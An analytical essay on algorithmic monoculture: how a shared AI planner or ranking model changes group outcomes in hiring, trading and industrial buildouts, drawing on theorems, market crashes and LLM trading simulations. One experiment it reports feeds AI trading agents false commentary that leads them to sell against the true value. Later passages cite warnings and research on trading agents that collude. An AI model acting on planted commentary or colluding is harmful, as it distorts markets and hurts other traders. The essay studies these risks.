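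When extreme errors are even more common, separate algorithms do badly. Peng and Garg (2024) proved in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that a market with many independent firms then ends up choosing at random, because the winners are the applicants whom some firm overrated most. With exponential errors, which fall in between, adding firms makes little difference. The Plackett-Luce model, where Kleinberg and Raghavan found no effect from sharing, also has errors with an exponential tail, so the two lines of work agree that variety helps a group choose when wildly optimistic errors are rare. Whether variety would help chip plants choose suppliers depends on how often a planner badly overrates a supplier, which nobody has measured.

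Peng and Garg also tested their first theorem with trained models. They used census records from Texas and defined a person's true value as whether their income was above a threshold. Five firms each hired 1,000 of 13,593 people, using simple models that each used two of ten facts about a person. They drew 50 sets of five models with similar accuracy. In 47 of the sets, the firms chose better when each used a different model than when they all shared one, whichever of the five it was.

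In California, the same was true of only 19 sets, although different models beat the average of the five shared markets in 44 sets. Peng and Garg suggest that the errors there may not meet their condition. The theorem assumes fully independent errors, but these models learned from real data and their errors were partly correlated. The Texas result is therefore the best evidence that variety still helps when errors are somewhat correlated.

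### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) proves a general limit on the group's loss. (Jon Kleinberg co-authored the original theorem.) The result covers any number of firms and any number of private and shared rankings, assuming that each firm freely chooses the ranking that serves it best. In any equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no firm gains by switching alone, the total is at least half the best possible total.

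The argument compares an equilibrium with the best possible outcome. When a firm chooses in the equilibrium, the option it would get in the best outcome has either been taken by an earlier firm or is still available. If the taken options make up at least half of the best total, the equilibrium reaches at least half of that total because it includes them. Otherwise, the options still available make up more than half. Adding up what each firm could expect from switching alone to the ranking it uses in the best outcome gives at least that much. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so together the firms must already be getting at least that much.

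No lower limit holds in general. In the example that proves this, there are two valuable options among a huge number of worthless ones. One shared ranking always puts the better of the two first and orders everything else at random. Another places both near the top, but in random order. If all the firms use the first ranking, they find one valuable option, and if they all use the second, they find both. Yet no firm gains by switching to the second alone. Both outcomes are monocultures, so the loss in this example comes from settling on the wrong shared ranking.

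The factor of two is an upper bound, and the ratio in the three-site case above is 1.014. But the theorem offers little reassurance, because its bound still allows an industry to lose half the value of its sites, and a buildout may not meet its premises.

The limit on the loss assumes that no option has a negative value, which excludes plants that lose money. It also assumes that each ranking is at least as likely to put any two options in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the others are placed. A planner with a systematic bias can violate this second assumption, for example by consistently ranking cheap land above a secure grid connection that is worth more. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the limit then rises gradually. If the right order is only (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.6 when δ is 0.2 and 5 when δ is 0.5.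 If the rankings can be wrong in any way, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

The limit also applies only when firms choose their rankings. A company that gets its planner bundled with other software, or must use the one its parent company picked, has not weighed the alternatives.

### Whether competitors look for different advice

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, a co-author of the original theorem, argue that competition should limit the harm. If every firm relies on the same ranking, a firm that finds new information can pick up good options that the others have missed. A shared ranking can therefore last only if it is accurate enough to leave little for such a firm to find. They expect competition to limit the harm even when nothing stops firms from choosing the same option. Drug companies with the same model would avoid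 working on the same compound, because only one could patent it.

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) analyses this pressure in a model of competing firms that earn less when their output matches a competitor's. Stronger competition led to more variety, though always less than was best for the group. Raghavan tested this by having language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if no other player gives it. The best language model depended on the number of competitors, so a model that is weaker on its own can be the better choice when everyone else has the strongest one. Changing the prompt affected a model's answers much less than switching to another model did.

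Firms that share a ranking can also use it differently. Suppose two firms each have time to approach one supplier, and the shared planner gives one supplier a 90% chance of being able to deliver and another a 50% chance. If both firms approach the first supplier, each has a 45% chance of a deal, so either would do better by switching to the second while the other stays. Splitting up raises the expected number of deals from 0.9 to 1.4.

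Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied this problem for any number of employers that share one score. When each can interview only a few applicants, employers that all pursue the top scores hire far fewer people in total than employers that take one another's choices into account, by a factor approaching the number of firms. Central control would barely improve on the second group's result.

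A firm has to know where its competitors are going, but Baek and colleagues show that it cannot reliably learn this from its own record. Even a choice between two groups of applicants can take hundreds of observations, and a company that picks a few plant sites in a decade will never have that many. They propose that the platform supplying the scores tell each firm how crowded each option is.

Copies of a planner may also be bad at making different choices from one another. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from another player of the same kind. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 4% for two people. Pairs of different models did better than copies but worse than people.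 The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure answer. They matched less often when told to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random.

Naming a city is much simpler than choosing where to build, and a real planner would have local data that other copies lack. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that copies of a model will choose differently just because each has a reason to. In the simulated freight market of Ezaki and colleagues, agreement was extreme on the first day, but whether it lasted depended on the market's rules.

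### Correlated alternatives and ensembles

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem and Peng and Garg's first result both assume that firms' private errors are independent. Real recruiters and algorithms make correlated errors, and the more correlated the alternatives are, the less a group loses by giving them up. The evidence on current AI models supports this reply. In the study of Fermi problems, the errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.59. At that level, a group that replaces them with one model gives up much less variety than the theorems assume.

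The other reply is that a shared planner can be an ensemble, which combines several models into one forecast. In principle, an ensemble can use all the information in the separate models, and so do at least as well as they do. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. The errors in each firm's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared firms with one shared estimate, firms with independent estimates, and firms that all used the average of those independent estimates. The ensemble did best, independent estimates came a close second, and the single shared estimate was somewhat further behind. The order was the same whether firms hired in turn or all at once.

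The ensemble does better because it uses all the information in every decision. When firms decide separately, each uses only its own estimate, and the most favourable estimate determines the market outcome, which is a crude way of combining them.

The simulated errors were independent, however, which makes both the ensemble and the separate estimates look better than they would with correlated errors. Averaging five independent estimates would reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.22. If the errors had a correlation of 0.59, the average would still have an error of 0.41.

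Cost is another obstacle, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. Somebody has to build and maintain every model in the ensemble, and each may add little to the others. An ensemble of human judgements would need the opinion of every firm's planners on every option, which would defeat the purpose of buying a planning model. When firms use separate models, each firm pays for its own, whereas the vendor of a shared planning model can save money by dropping the models that add least to the ensemble.

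A single planner, whether or not it is an ensemble, has one practical advantage. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a bias is easier to find and correct when one ranking explains every outcome than when outcomes depend on many rankings and the order in which firms choose.

### The loss of exploration

Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. Firms learn about an option by using it. If a new type of cooling equipment performs badly in its first two installations, a shared planner may stop recommending it. Then no firm buys it, and nobody finds out whether the early failures were bad luck. With separate planners, one firm might have had a better first experience and kept ordering the equipment.

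They model this as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing repeatedly between options with unknown success rates. There are two options, and everyone starts with the same few results for each. At every step, a user picks the option with the better record so far, without experimenting. Under monoculture, each user sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, users are split into groups that each see only their own results. The test is whether the combined results at the end correctly show which option is better.

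Hedden and Raghavan proved that monoculture fails this test more often if the process runs long enough. A single group can settle permanently on the worse option after an unlucky start. If this happens with probability p, then k groups all make the same mistake with probability p^k, given the same starting results. With p = 0.2 and five groups, that is about 0.03%. As long as the groups do not all settle on the same option, they keep producing data about both, and their combined record eventually shows which is better.

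In this model, every firm can use the same option, whereas only one firm can hire a given person or build on a given site. When options are exclusive, firms that choose later have to take lower-ranked ones, which forces some exploration. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran a second simulation with 100 options and 200 rounds, in which no two firms could use the same option in the same round. All firms saw all results, but under polyculture they started from different initial information. Polyculture still earned more total reward than a single shared estimate, and the evidence it produced identified the best options better by the end. An ensemble that pooled the initial information earned clearly more than either and identified the best options about as well as polyculture.

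The objection could be weaker in practice because large online platforms already experiment on purpose, and a few customers who like risk or have different needs can produce enough new information for everyone. But a search engine can try out a doubtful result and lose almost nothing, while a company that orders doubtful cooling equipment for a whole data centre may lose a year. The objection could also be weaker because the theorem describes what happens after many rounds. A buildout may have only a handful, so separate planners might not have time to discover what the shared one missed.

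### From choosing sites to deciding how much to build

These results concern which options firms choose, but a shared planner in a buildout also influences how much they build. Some of the reasoning still applies. A firm adopts the more accurate planner for its own benefit, and the group benefits from variety, though less as the alternatives become more correlated.

The exclusivity of the options does not carry over to capacity decisions. When one firm takes a site, the next has to choose another, so two firms with the same ranking cannot make exactly the same mistake. With capacity they can. If a shared planner overestimates demand by 20%, all 20 firms in a stage can build 20% too much. The factor-of-two limit does not apply either, because its proof depends on firms dividing up a fixed set of options.

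The conflict between the firm and the group can therefore be much larger. In the earlier stage of 20 equal firms, each firm's own forecast has a standard error of 20%, the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the error in the stage's total is 11.6%. If every firm adopts a shared planner with an error of 15% and follows it exactly, each firm's error falls from 20% to 15%, but the error in the total rises from 11.6% to 15%. Any shared planner with an error between 11.6% and 20% helps each firm while making the total less accurate, a far wider range than in the three-site case. If the firms would otherwise use different AI models whose errors have a correlation of 0.59, the error in the total is about 16% without a shared planner, and the range shrinks to between 16% and 20%.

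Ensembles look even better for quantities than for rankings. If 20 equal firms all follow the average of 20 models, the error in their total is the same as if each firm followed a different one of those models, and each firm's own plan is usually more accurate. The group keeps the full benefit of averaging as long as all 20 models stay in the ensemble.

The calculation assumes that each firm cares only about the accuracy of its own forecast, but a firm's profit also depends on what the others build. If competitors build too much, prices fall and the firm should build less. Economists call such decisions strategic substitutes. Decisions are strategic complements when a firm does best by doing more as the others do more.

 

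Hellwig and Veldkamp (2009), in *Knowing What Others Know*, proved that people prefer information others do not have when their actions are substitutes, and want to know what others know when their actions are complements. Firms within one stage of a buildout compete for the same customers, so they have some reason to want different forecasts. Firms in different stages depend on one another. A data-centre company gains little from being the only one to foresee a boom if the utilities have not planned the power for it, so it has a reason to want the forecast that the utilities use.

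## Copying others and sharing a model in automated trading

A firm can match other firms' plans by buying the planner they use or by copying what they build. Firms act alike in both cases, but for different reasons, and a measure that prevents one kind of similarity may have no effect on the other. Most of the evidence comes from financial markets, where traders have used automated models for decades and exchanges record every trade.

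### How copying produces a shared mistake

The standard account of herding comes from two 1992 papers, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* by Abhijit Banerjee and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both, people decide one after another. Each person has private information and sees what earlier people chose, but not why they chose it.

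In Banerjee's example, 100 diners choose in turn between two restaurants, and each can see the earlier choices. At first they all think restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one. Then 99 of them receive private information in favour of B, and one receives information in favour of A. If that one diner chooses first, she goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had information in favour of A, which cancels out her own information in favour of B, so she follows the initial preference and goes to A too. She would have gone to A whatever her own information was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and reasons just as she did. All 100 end up at A, although their combined information strongly favours B.

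Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call this an information cascade. It begins when earlier choices outweigh what any one person knows privately, so each person does best by ignoring their own information.

The same thing could happen to 100 firms that decide in turn whether to build a plant. Suppose each firm's own forecast is right 60% of the time, and a firm follows its own forecast when the rest of the evidence is balanced. If the first two firms build, the third infers that both had favourable forecasts. These outweigh its own forecast even if that is unfavourable, so it builds, and so does every firm after it. The first two firms are both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and both right with probability 0.36. If they disagree, the next two firms are in the same position as the first two. The chance that the cascade goes the wrong way is therefore 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%.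 A majority vote of all 100 forecasts would be wrong only about 2% of the time. In the cascade, fewer than four forecasts on average influence the outcome.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that cascades are also fragile because they are based on so little information. In this example, even after fifty firms have built, one unfavourable public forecast as reliable as a single firm's would stop firms whose own forecasts are unfavourable from building.

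Firms that share a planner all start with the same forecast instead of copying one another in sequence. If the planner in the example is right 60% of the time, all 100 firms are wrong together 40% of the time. That is worse than the cascade's 31%, because a cascade uses at least a few separate forecasts.

The two causes can also combine. A firm with doubts about demand may see nineteen competitors expanding and treat their plans as nineteen separate opinions. If the same planner produced all nineteen, a firm that follows them is dropping its own evidence in favour of a single forecast. Nobody has measured how often this happens in industry.

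### What evidence would separate the two causes

Similar behaviour alone doesn't show whether firms copied each other or shared a model. To tell, an investigator needs to know when each firm decided and what it could see at the time, or has to run an experiment that controls both.

| Test | If firms copy one another | If firms share a model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare early and late decisions | Agreement grows as firms see earlier choices | Firms agree from the first decision |
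| Hide competitors' decisions | Agreement falls | Agreement stays the same |
| Change which firm decides first | The outcome may change | The outcome stays the same |
| Change the model that some firms use | Other firms change later, after seeing the results | Its users all change at once, and other firms do not |

A third explanation is that the firms read the same news. Firms with different models may agree on the first day, without seeing one another's decisions, because they all use the same official demand figures. A test for a shared model should therefore also compare firms that have the same data but different models.

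Language models may copy less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory experiments on investment herding with language models, which herded less than the human participants had, according to preliminary results. This eases concerns about copying, but not about agents agreeing because they share a model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show mathematically that when many agents run on one foundation model, adding more agents cannot reduce their average loss in the worst cases below a certain level.

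### The losses of August 2007

Quantitative hedge funds use statistical models to pick shares. Many buy the shares their model rates as cheap and bet against those it rates as expensive, so that they can profit whether the market rises or falls. In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of these funds suddenly lost large amounts at the same time.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated quantitative funds' losses in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, which bought shares that had recently done worse than the market and bet against those that had done better. The simulated strategy lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and gained 5.92% on 10 August. Many real funds traded with borrowed money, which multiplied their losses.

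Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded cash. Its selling pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned. It also bought back shares it had bet against, which pushed up the prices of shares that similar funds were betting against. Those funds then lost money and had to sell as well. The rebound on 10 August fits this account, in which prices had moved because of forced trading rather than news about the companies. The explanation remains a hypothesis that they inferred from simulated returns.

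This event is closer to a shared model than to herding. Funds kept their trades secret, so they had little chance to copy one another. They probably held similar shares because their different models used common data and methods, drawn from the same price records and published research. The overlap did little harm until a fund had to sell. Its sales then pushed down the prices of shares that other funds held, which spread the losses.

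### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. Ross and colleagues estimate that nearly $1 trillion in value briefly disappeared.

The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a large fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.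 In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

The exchange's systems then paused futures trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover. Meanwhile, many automated traders in individual shares had stopped trading because prices had moved further than their safety limits allowed. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had been minutes earlier.

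The crash is closer to herding, because the programs reacted to one another's trades through prices and volume. But it was not an information cascade, because the selling program followed a rule about volume rather than inferring from other people's sales that shares were worth less. Ross and colleagues cite the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting at the same time. That description fits the safety pauses well, but not how the fall began.

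### Language models as traders

Andrew Lo also co-wrote *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the study of AI trading agents that was the source of the error-floor figure in the first section. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. The models answered separately, so copying cannot explain any agreement between them.

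The researchers wanted to know whether the models traded alike for reasons other than correctly reading the gap between a share's price and its value. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, every competent trader should buy, and agreement on that is harmless. The researchers averaged each model's trades over five attempts per scenario, used a regression to remove the part explained by the price gap, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

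The correlation was higher when the two models were more capable. A pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, accounted for 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, and its average ranking on a chatbot leaderboard accounted for 47.5%. Whether the same company had built both models made no clear difference. The remaining part of a single model's trades had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, about half. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, at which averaging twenty models reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

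A correlation between the remaining parts of two models' trades does not necessarily mean that they share an error, since two models that both sensibly trade less in a volatile market will be correlated. Averaging five attempts also removes some random scatter, so the averages are more alike than single decisions would be. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so the evidence that correlation rises with capability is weaker than 21 independent observations would be. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern among hundreds of models that answered exam questions, although part of it may come from how they measured agreement.

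Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for a single share. Its true value was 100 at first, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The AI agents in each run all used the same model and saw a noisy estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it. The researchers measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

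Prices became more accurate as AI agents replaced the random traders, with the tracking error falling steadily for all three models tested. In a market with only AI agents, the error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value, even though Sonnet was the most capable of the three. The agents' agreement helped here because they were all pushing the price in the right direction.

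In another version, every agent received the same eight pieces of false market commentary in every round, all saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and that agents should use a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120 and the price was still near 100, the agents should have bought, but a trader who believed the commentary would put the value at about 92 to 96 and sell. With only AI agents in the market, the tracking error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with harmless commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

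This is strong evidence that shared false information can turn a stabilising group of traders into a harmful one, but weaker evidence about shared models. The agents in each run shared both the model and the commentary, and the experiment did not separate their effects. According to the paper's analysis, mixing models from different companies would remove only the agreement that comes from similar design and training, while the effect of the commentary would remain. The agents also started with identical holdings and cash, so they reached their limits at about the same time, which made them act alike for a reason unrelated to forecasting.

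The simulated market also had no informed trader who could trade against the AI agents. In a real market, someone who had checked the company's accounts could have profited by buying the shares they were wrongly selling.

### Shared opinions and shared safety rules

Simulations of AI-managed savings suggest that a shared model is not the main danger in a general sell-off. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage many clients' money, using real share returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms opinions about 20 large US companies, adjusts the client's holdings, checks the risk and trades. The agents follow written rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the correlation between their opinions on measurements of real models, including the floor that Ross and colleagues found.

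In the main version, one provider's model serves 80.5% of clients, which was the leading provider's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. The agents' opinions are then equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because different companies' models also tend to agree.

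Kohli measured the damage by the worst 1% of five-day market moves that the agents caused. These falls were at least 0.62% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The falls were no larger when the agents relied on fewer providers. The agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, which led to crowding in particular shares but little selling of the market as a whole.

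The market-wide selling came mainly from automatic safety rules. Half of the agents sold when volatility rose above a target, and 30% of them halved their clients' investments after a loss of more than 15%. Because all the agents applied the same risk formula to the same prices, many of them sold at once. The falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a conventional automated adviser that used the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered days.

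The remedies that worked in the simulation changed the agents' trading rules rather than their models. Giving agents different safety thresholds, spreading their trades over five days and capping their trading on extreme days together cut market-wide falls by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones had no detectable effect on the falls. Adding random noise to the agents' opinions made them trade far more and reduced clients' returns, and at the highest setting it made the falls larger.

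Concentration mattered when only one provider's model went wrong. A burst of false information that affected only the dominant provider lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, however the clients were divided among them.

Kohli also added the agents to records of past crises. If they had managed 10% of the market, they would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, beyond the actual fall of 39.7%. In the slower decline of 2008, they would have made the low slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

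The finding that opinions do little harm to the whole market probably doesn't apply to a buildout. The simulation keeps each client's overall investment in shares near a fixed target, so a shared opinion can hardly change the total invested. In a buildout, the capacity forecast directly sets the total to be built.

The finding about safety rules could well apply to equipment makers. If twenty of them had different forecasts but the same rule to freeze expansion when orders fall by 15%, one bad quarter could stop all twenty from expanding at once. Whether firms have such similar rules is unknown.

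### Evidence from actual investments

Data on real investments are scarcer than simulations and harder to interpret. Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy*, studied money flowing into and out of shares in 19 emerging markets between 2000 and 2024. In their theory, the funds' effect on these flows depends on the share of the variance in their forecast errors that is common to all of them, which plays the same role as the correlation r in the first section. The theory predicts that funds with diverse models steady the flows because their errors cancel, while funds with similar models make withdrawals worse after a change in US interest-rate policy, but only when the economy is already under stress.

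The data support the second prediction, with qualifications. Outflows after US policy shocks were larger when the measure of algorithmic herding was high, but only in volatile periods. Faster trading alone had no comparable effect. Toledo and colleagues report that the herding result is statistically significant only if they use the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, to define periods of stress, and that it weakens if they exclude the 2008–09 crisis.

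Toledo and colleagues describe a study of actual holdings by Meng and Chen (2026), who theorize that systemic risk rises more than proportionally as more investors adopt AI. Meng and Chen found support for this theory in the quarterly reports in which large US investment managers list their shares.

Neither dataset distinguishes copying from sharing a model. A quarterly list of holdings shows that two funds ended up with the same shares, but not which one bought first or whether either knew about the other's trades. Most years in the emerging-market data also predate the widespread use of language models, so the results describe older trading software.

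### How the Bank of England sees the risk

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, published in April 2026, it found little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. Few seemed to use it for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading, partly because firms judged that systems they could not interpret or predict were not worth the risk.

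The committee expected the risk to grow, possibly fast. It also warned that a firm deciding whether to use AI agents may not consider the harm to others, such as sharper market movements. This is the same conflict between firm and group described in the previous section.

Adoption had increased by the autumn, mostly with people still in control. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire used AI agents to support human decisions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Fewer (46%) used agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. In November the committee still considered agent use limited in systemically important functions. But it warned that agents responding to similar information could speed up withdrawals and market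 movements even if each one worked as intended.

The Bank of England is also trying to find out when AI traders act alike. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described simulations that would show under what conditions trading agents might herd. She added that the work could explore how agents' objectives should best take public policy into account. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is running one such simulation, *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and researchers plan to compare them with simpler rule-based traders and look for what makes their behaviour correlated.

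Regulators often use "herding" for any similar behaviour, whether or not the firms copy one another. Researchers can distinguish copying from sharing a model more easily in a simulation than in market data, because they can hide the agents' trades from one another and see whether the agents still trade alike.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (traders' readiness to buy and sell) (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Collusion differs from both copying and sharing a model because colluding agents coordinate to earn more at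 other traders' expense. Toledo and colleagues cite research in which trading algorithms learned to collude without communicating.

### Why factories differ from share prices

Prices can adjust in seconds, but factory capacity takes years to change. In 2010 most share prices had recovered within half an hour, and in 2007 the simulated strategy regained most of its losses on the fourth day. In both cases, trading had pushed prices away from what the companies were worth, and prices returned once the pressure stopped. A surplus of chip plants does not reverse this way, because the plants remain after the firms discover their mistake.

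Markets can also pause trading. In 2010, a five-second pause was enough to reverse the fall in the futures price. The Bank of England has been exploring "kill switches" for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A firm can stop building a plant halfway, but by then it has spent much of the money, and stopping delays every customer that was counting on the plant.

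Betting against a shared mistake is also harder in industry than in trading. An investor who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it immediately and profit when the price recovers. A company that thinks its industry is building too few transformers has to raise the money for a factory, find a site and wait years to learn whether it was right.

The slower pace of industrial buildouts also changes the balance between copying and sharing a model. High-frequency traders have milliseconds to react to one another, while industrial firms announce their plans months or years before they finish building. Firms that decide late therefore have much more time to study and copy what others have announced. There is also time to check a forecast, but that requires a second source of information.

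## How one planning error reaches every stage of a buildout

Firms within one stage of a buildout are substitutes, because a chip plant that cannot get a machine from one equipment maker may be able to buy it from another. Firms in different stages are complements, because a chip plant needs both machines and electricity to run them. A shared planner makes firms' errors coincide, which is harmful within a stage because rival equipment makers cannot make up for one another's shortfalls. Across stages, coinciding errors at least keep capacity in proportion, so less of it stands idle for lack of something else.

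### The smallest stage

Suppose final demand requires 100 units of capacity at each of the five stages. If the chip plants build 70 units and the other stages build 100, the industry can deliver only 70, and 30 units stand idle at each of the other four stages. If every stage builds 70, the industry still delivers only 70, but none of its capacity is idle.

The current data-centre boom has mismatches of this kind. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. A year later, Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reported that US developers faced a shortfall through 2028 of about a third of the electricity they would need to run the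 chips Morgan Stanley expects manufacturers to sell. The stage with the least capacity can also change. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Bullwhip*, describes shortages that moved from graphics chips in 2023 to memory, then to processors, hard disks and data centres.

None of this is evidence that the companies share a planner. One would expect mismatched stages if each stage were planned separately, and Bryant notes that estimates of how much computing capacity companies will build still differ widely.

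The rule that the smallest stage sets output is also a little too strict. Bryant mentions one way around it, which is to replace older chips in existing data centres with newer ones that do more computing with the same electricity.

### When a group gains from shared errors

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, worked out when a group benefits from having the same information. In their model, many small, identical firms each choose an action, such as how much to produce or invest. Each firm's best choice depends on an unknown, such as the strength of demand, and on the other firms' average choice. Each firm has a private signal of demand with its own error, and a public signal whose error is the same for every firm.

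Angeletos and Pavan describe the firms' information by its accuracy and its commonality. Accuracy is the precision of each firm's forecast. Commonality, written δ, is the correlation between two firms' forecast errors, so it plays the same role as r in the first section. A further number, α, measures how much a firm wants to raise its own action when the average action rises by one unit. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Each firm chooses

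(1 − α) × (the choice it would make if everyone knew demand) + α × (the average choice of the others)

using its best estimate of both quantities. When α is positive, firms give the public signal more weight than its accuracy alone would justify, because it also helps them predict what the others will do. When α is negative, they rely more on their private signals.

Forecast errors harm the group in two ways. Common errors move the group's total away from the right level, and private errors scatter the firms around their average. If commonality rises while accuracy stays the same, the total becomes less reliable and the firms become more alike. Angeletos and Pavan proved that, when firms' own incentives match the interests of the group, this exchange helps if the actions are complements and harms if they are substitutes. Their equations imply that, for a given accuracy, the loss is proportional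 to

(1 − α)/[1 − α(1 − δ)]

When all firms make the same error, the loss is 1 − α times what it would be if their errors were independent. Here α is the amount by which each firm would change its output when the average firm adds one unit. If α is −1, each firm would cut its output by one unit, and sharing all errors doubles the loss. If α is 0.5, each firm would add half a unit, and sharing all errors halves the loss.

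Two of the paper's applications resemble the two relationships in a buildout. In one, producers decide how much to make before they know demand, and the price falls as total output rises. Their decisions are substitutes, so commonality is harmful. In the other, companies invest in a new sector, and each investment earns more if the others invest too. Commonality is beneficial in this case, and the companies coordinate less than would be best for the group. Angeletos and Pavan also found that when firms compete by choosing quantities, as rival chip plants do when they decide how much to build, total profits fall as commonality rises.

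The theorem holds accuracy fixed, but a firm usually adopts a shared planner because it is more accurate. In the example of producers who face uncertain demand, a more precise public signal always helps, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the harm from making errors more alike. Matching is also not always good for the group, even when each member wants to match the others. Angeletos and Pavan discuss markets in which traders gain by guessing what other traders will guess, but the group gains nothing from their agreement. Better public information can make such a group worse off.

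In the model, every firm has the same relationship with every other firm, but a buildout contains both complements and substitutes. Applying both results to a buildout is therefore an inference, although simple arithmetic shows how the results combine.

### Four ways to divide the planning

In the hypothetical buildout from the first section, each of the five stages has 20 equal firms and needs 100 units of capacity. Each planner's forecast has a standard error of 20%. The industry's output equals the capacity of the smallest stage, up to a maximum of 100 units, because customers want no more than that.

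Suppose first that one planner serves all 100 firms. Every stage then has the same percentage error, and output falls below 100 only when the planner's forecast is too low. If the error follows a bell curve, the shortfall averages about 0.4 standard errors, or 8 units, counting overestimates as zero shortfall. Average output is therefore 92. Output falls below 80 when the forecast is more than one standard error too low, which happens 16% of the time.

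If each of the 100 firms has its own planner and the errors are independent, the error in each stage's total is only 4.5%. But the smallest of the five totals is usually below 100, so output averages about 95. It almost never falls below 80.

A third possibility is to organise the industry as 20 rival chains, each with one firm from every stage and one planner for all five firms. Errors then cancel across the chains, while each chain's stages stay in proportion. Average output is about 98, the best result. A large company that plans its own power, chips and data centres together would resemble such a chain.

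The worst arrangement has one planner for each stage, so all utilities follow one forecast and all chip plants follow another. Rivals then make identical errors, the stages do not match, and average output is only 77. Software vendors often specialise by industry, so this arrangement may be more likely than one planner for everything, though nobody has measured how planning software is spread across the stages of a real buildout.

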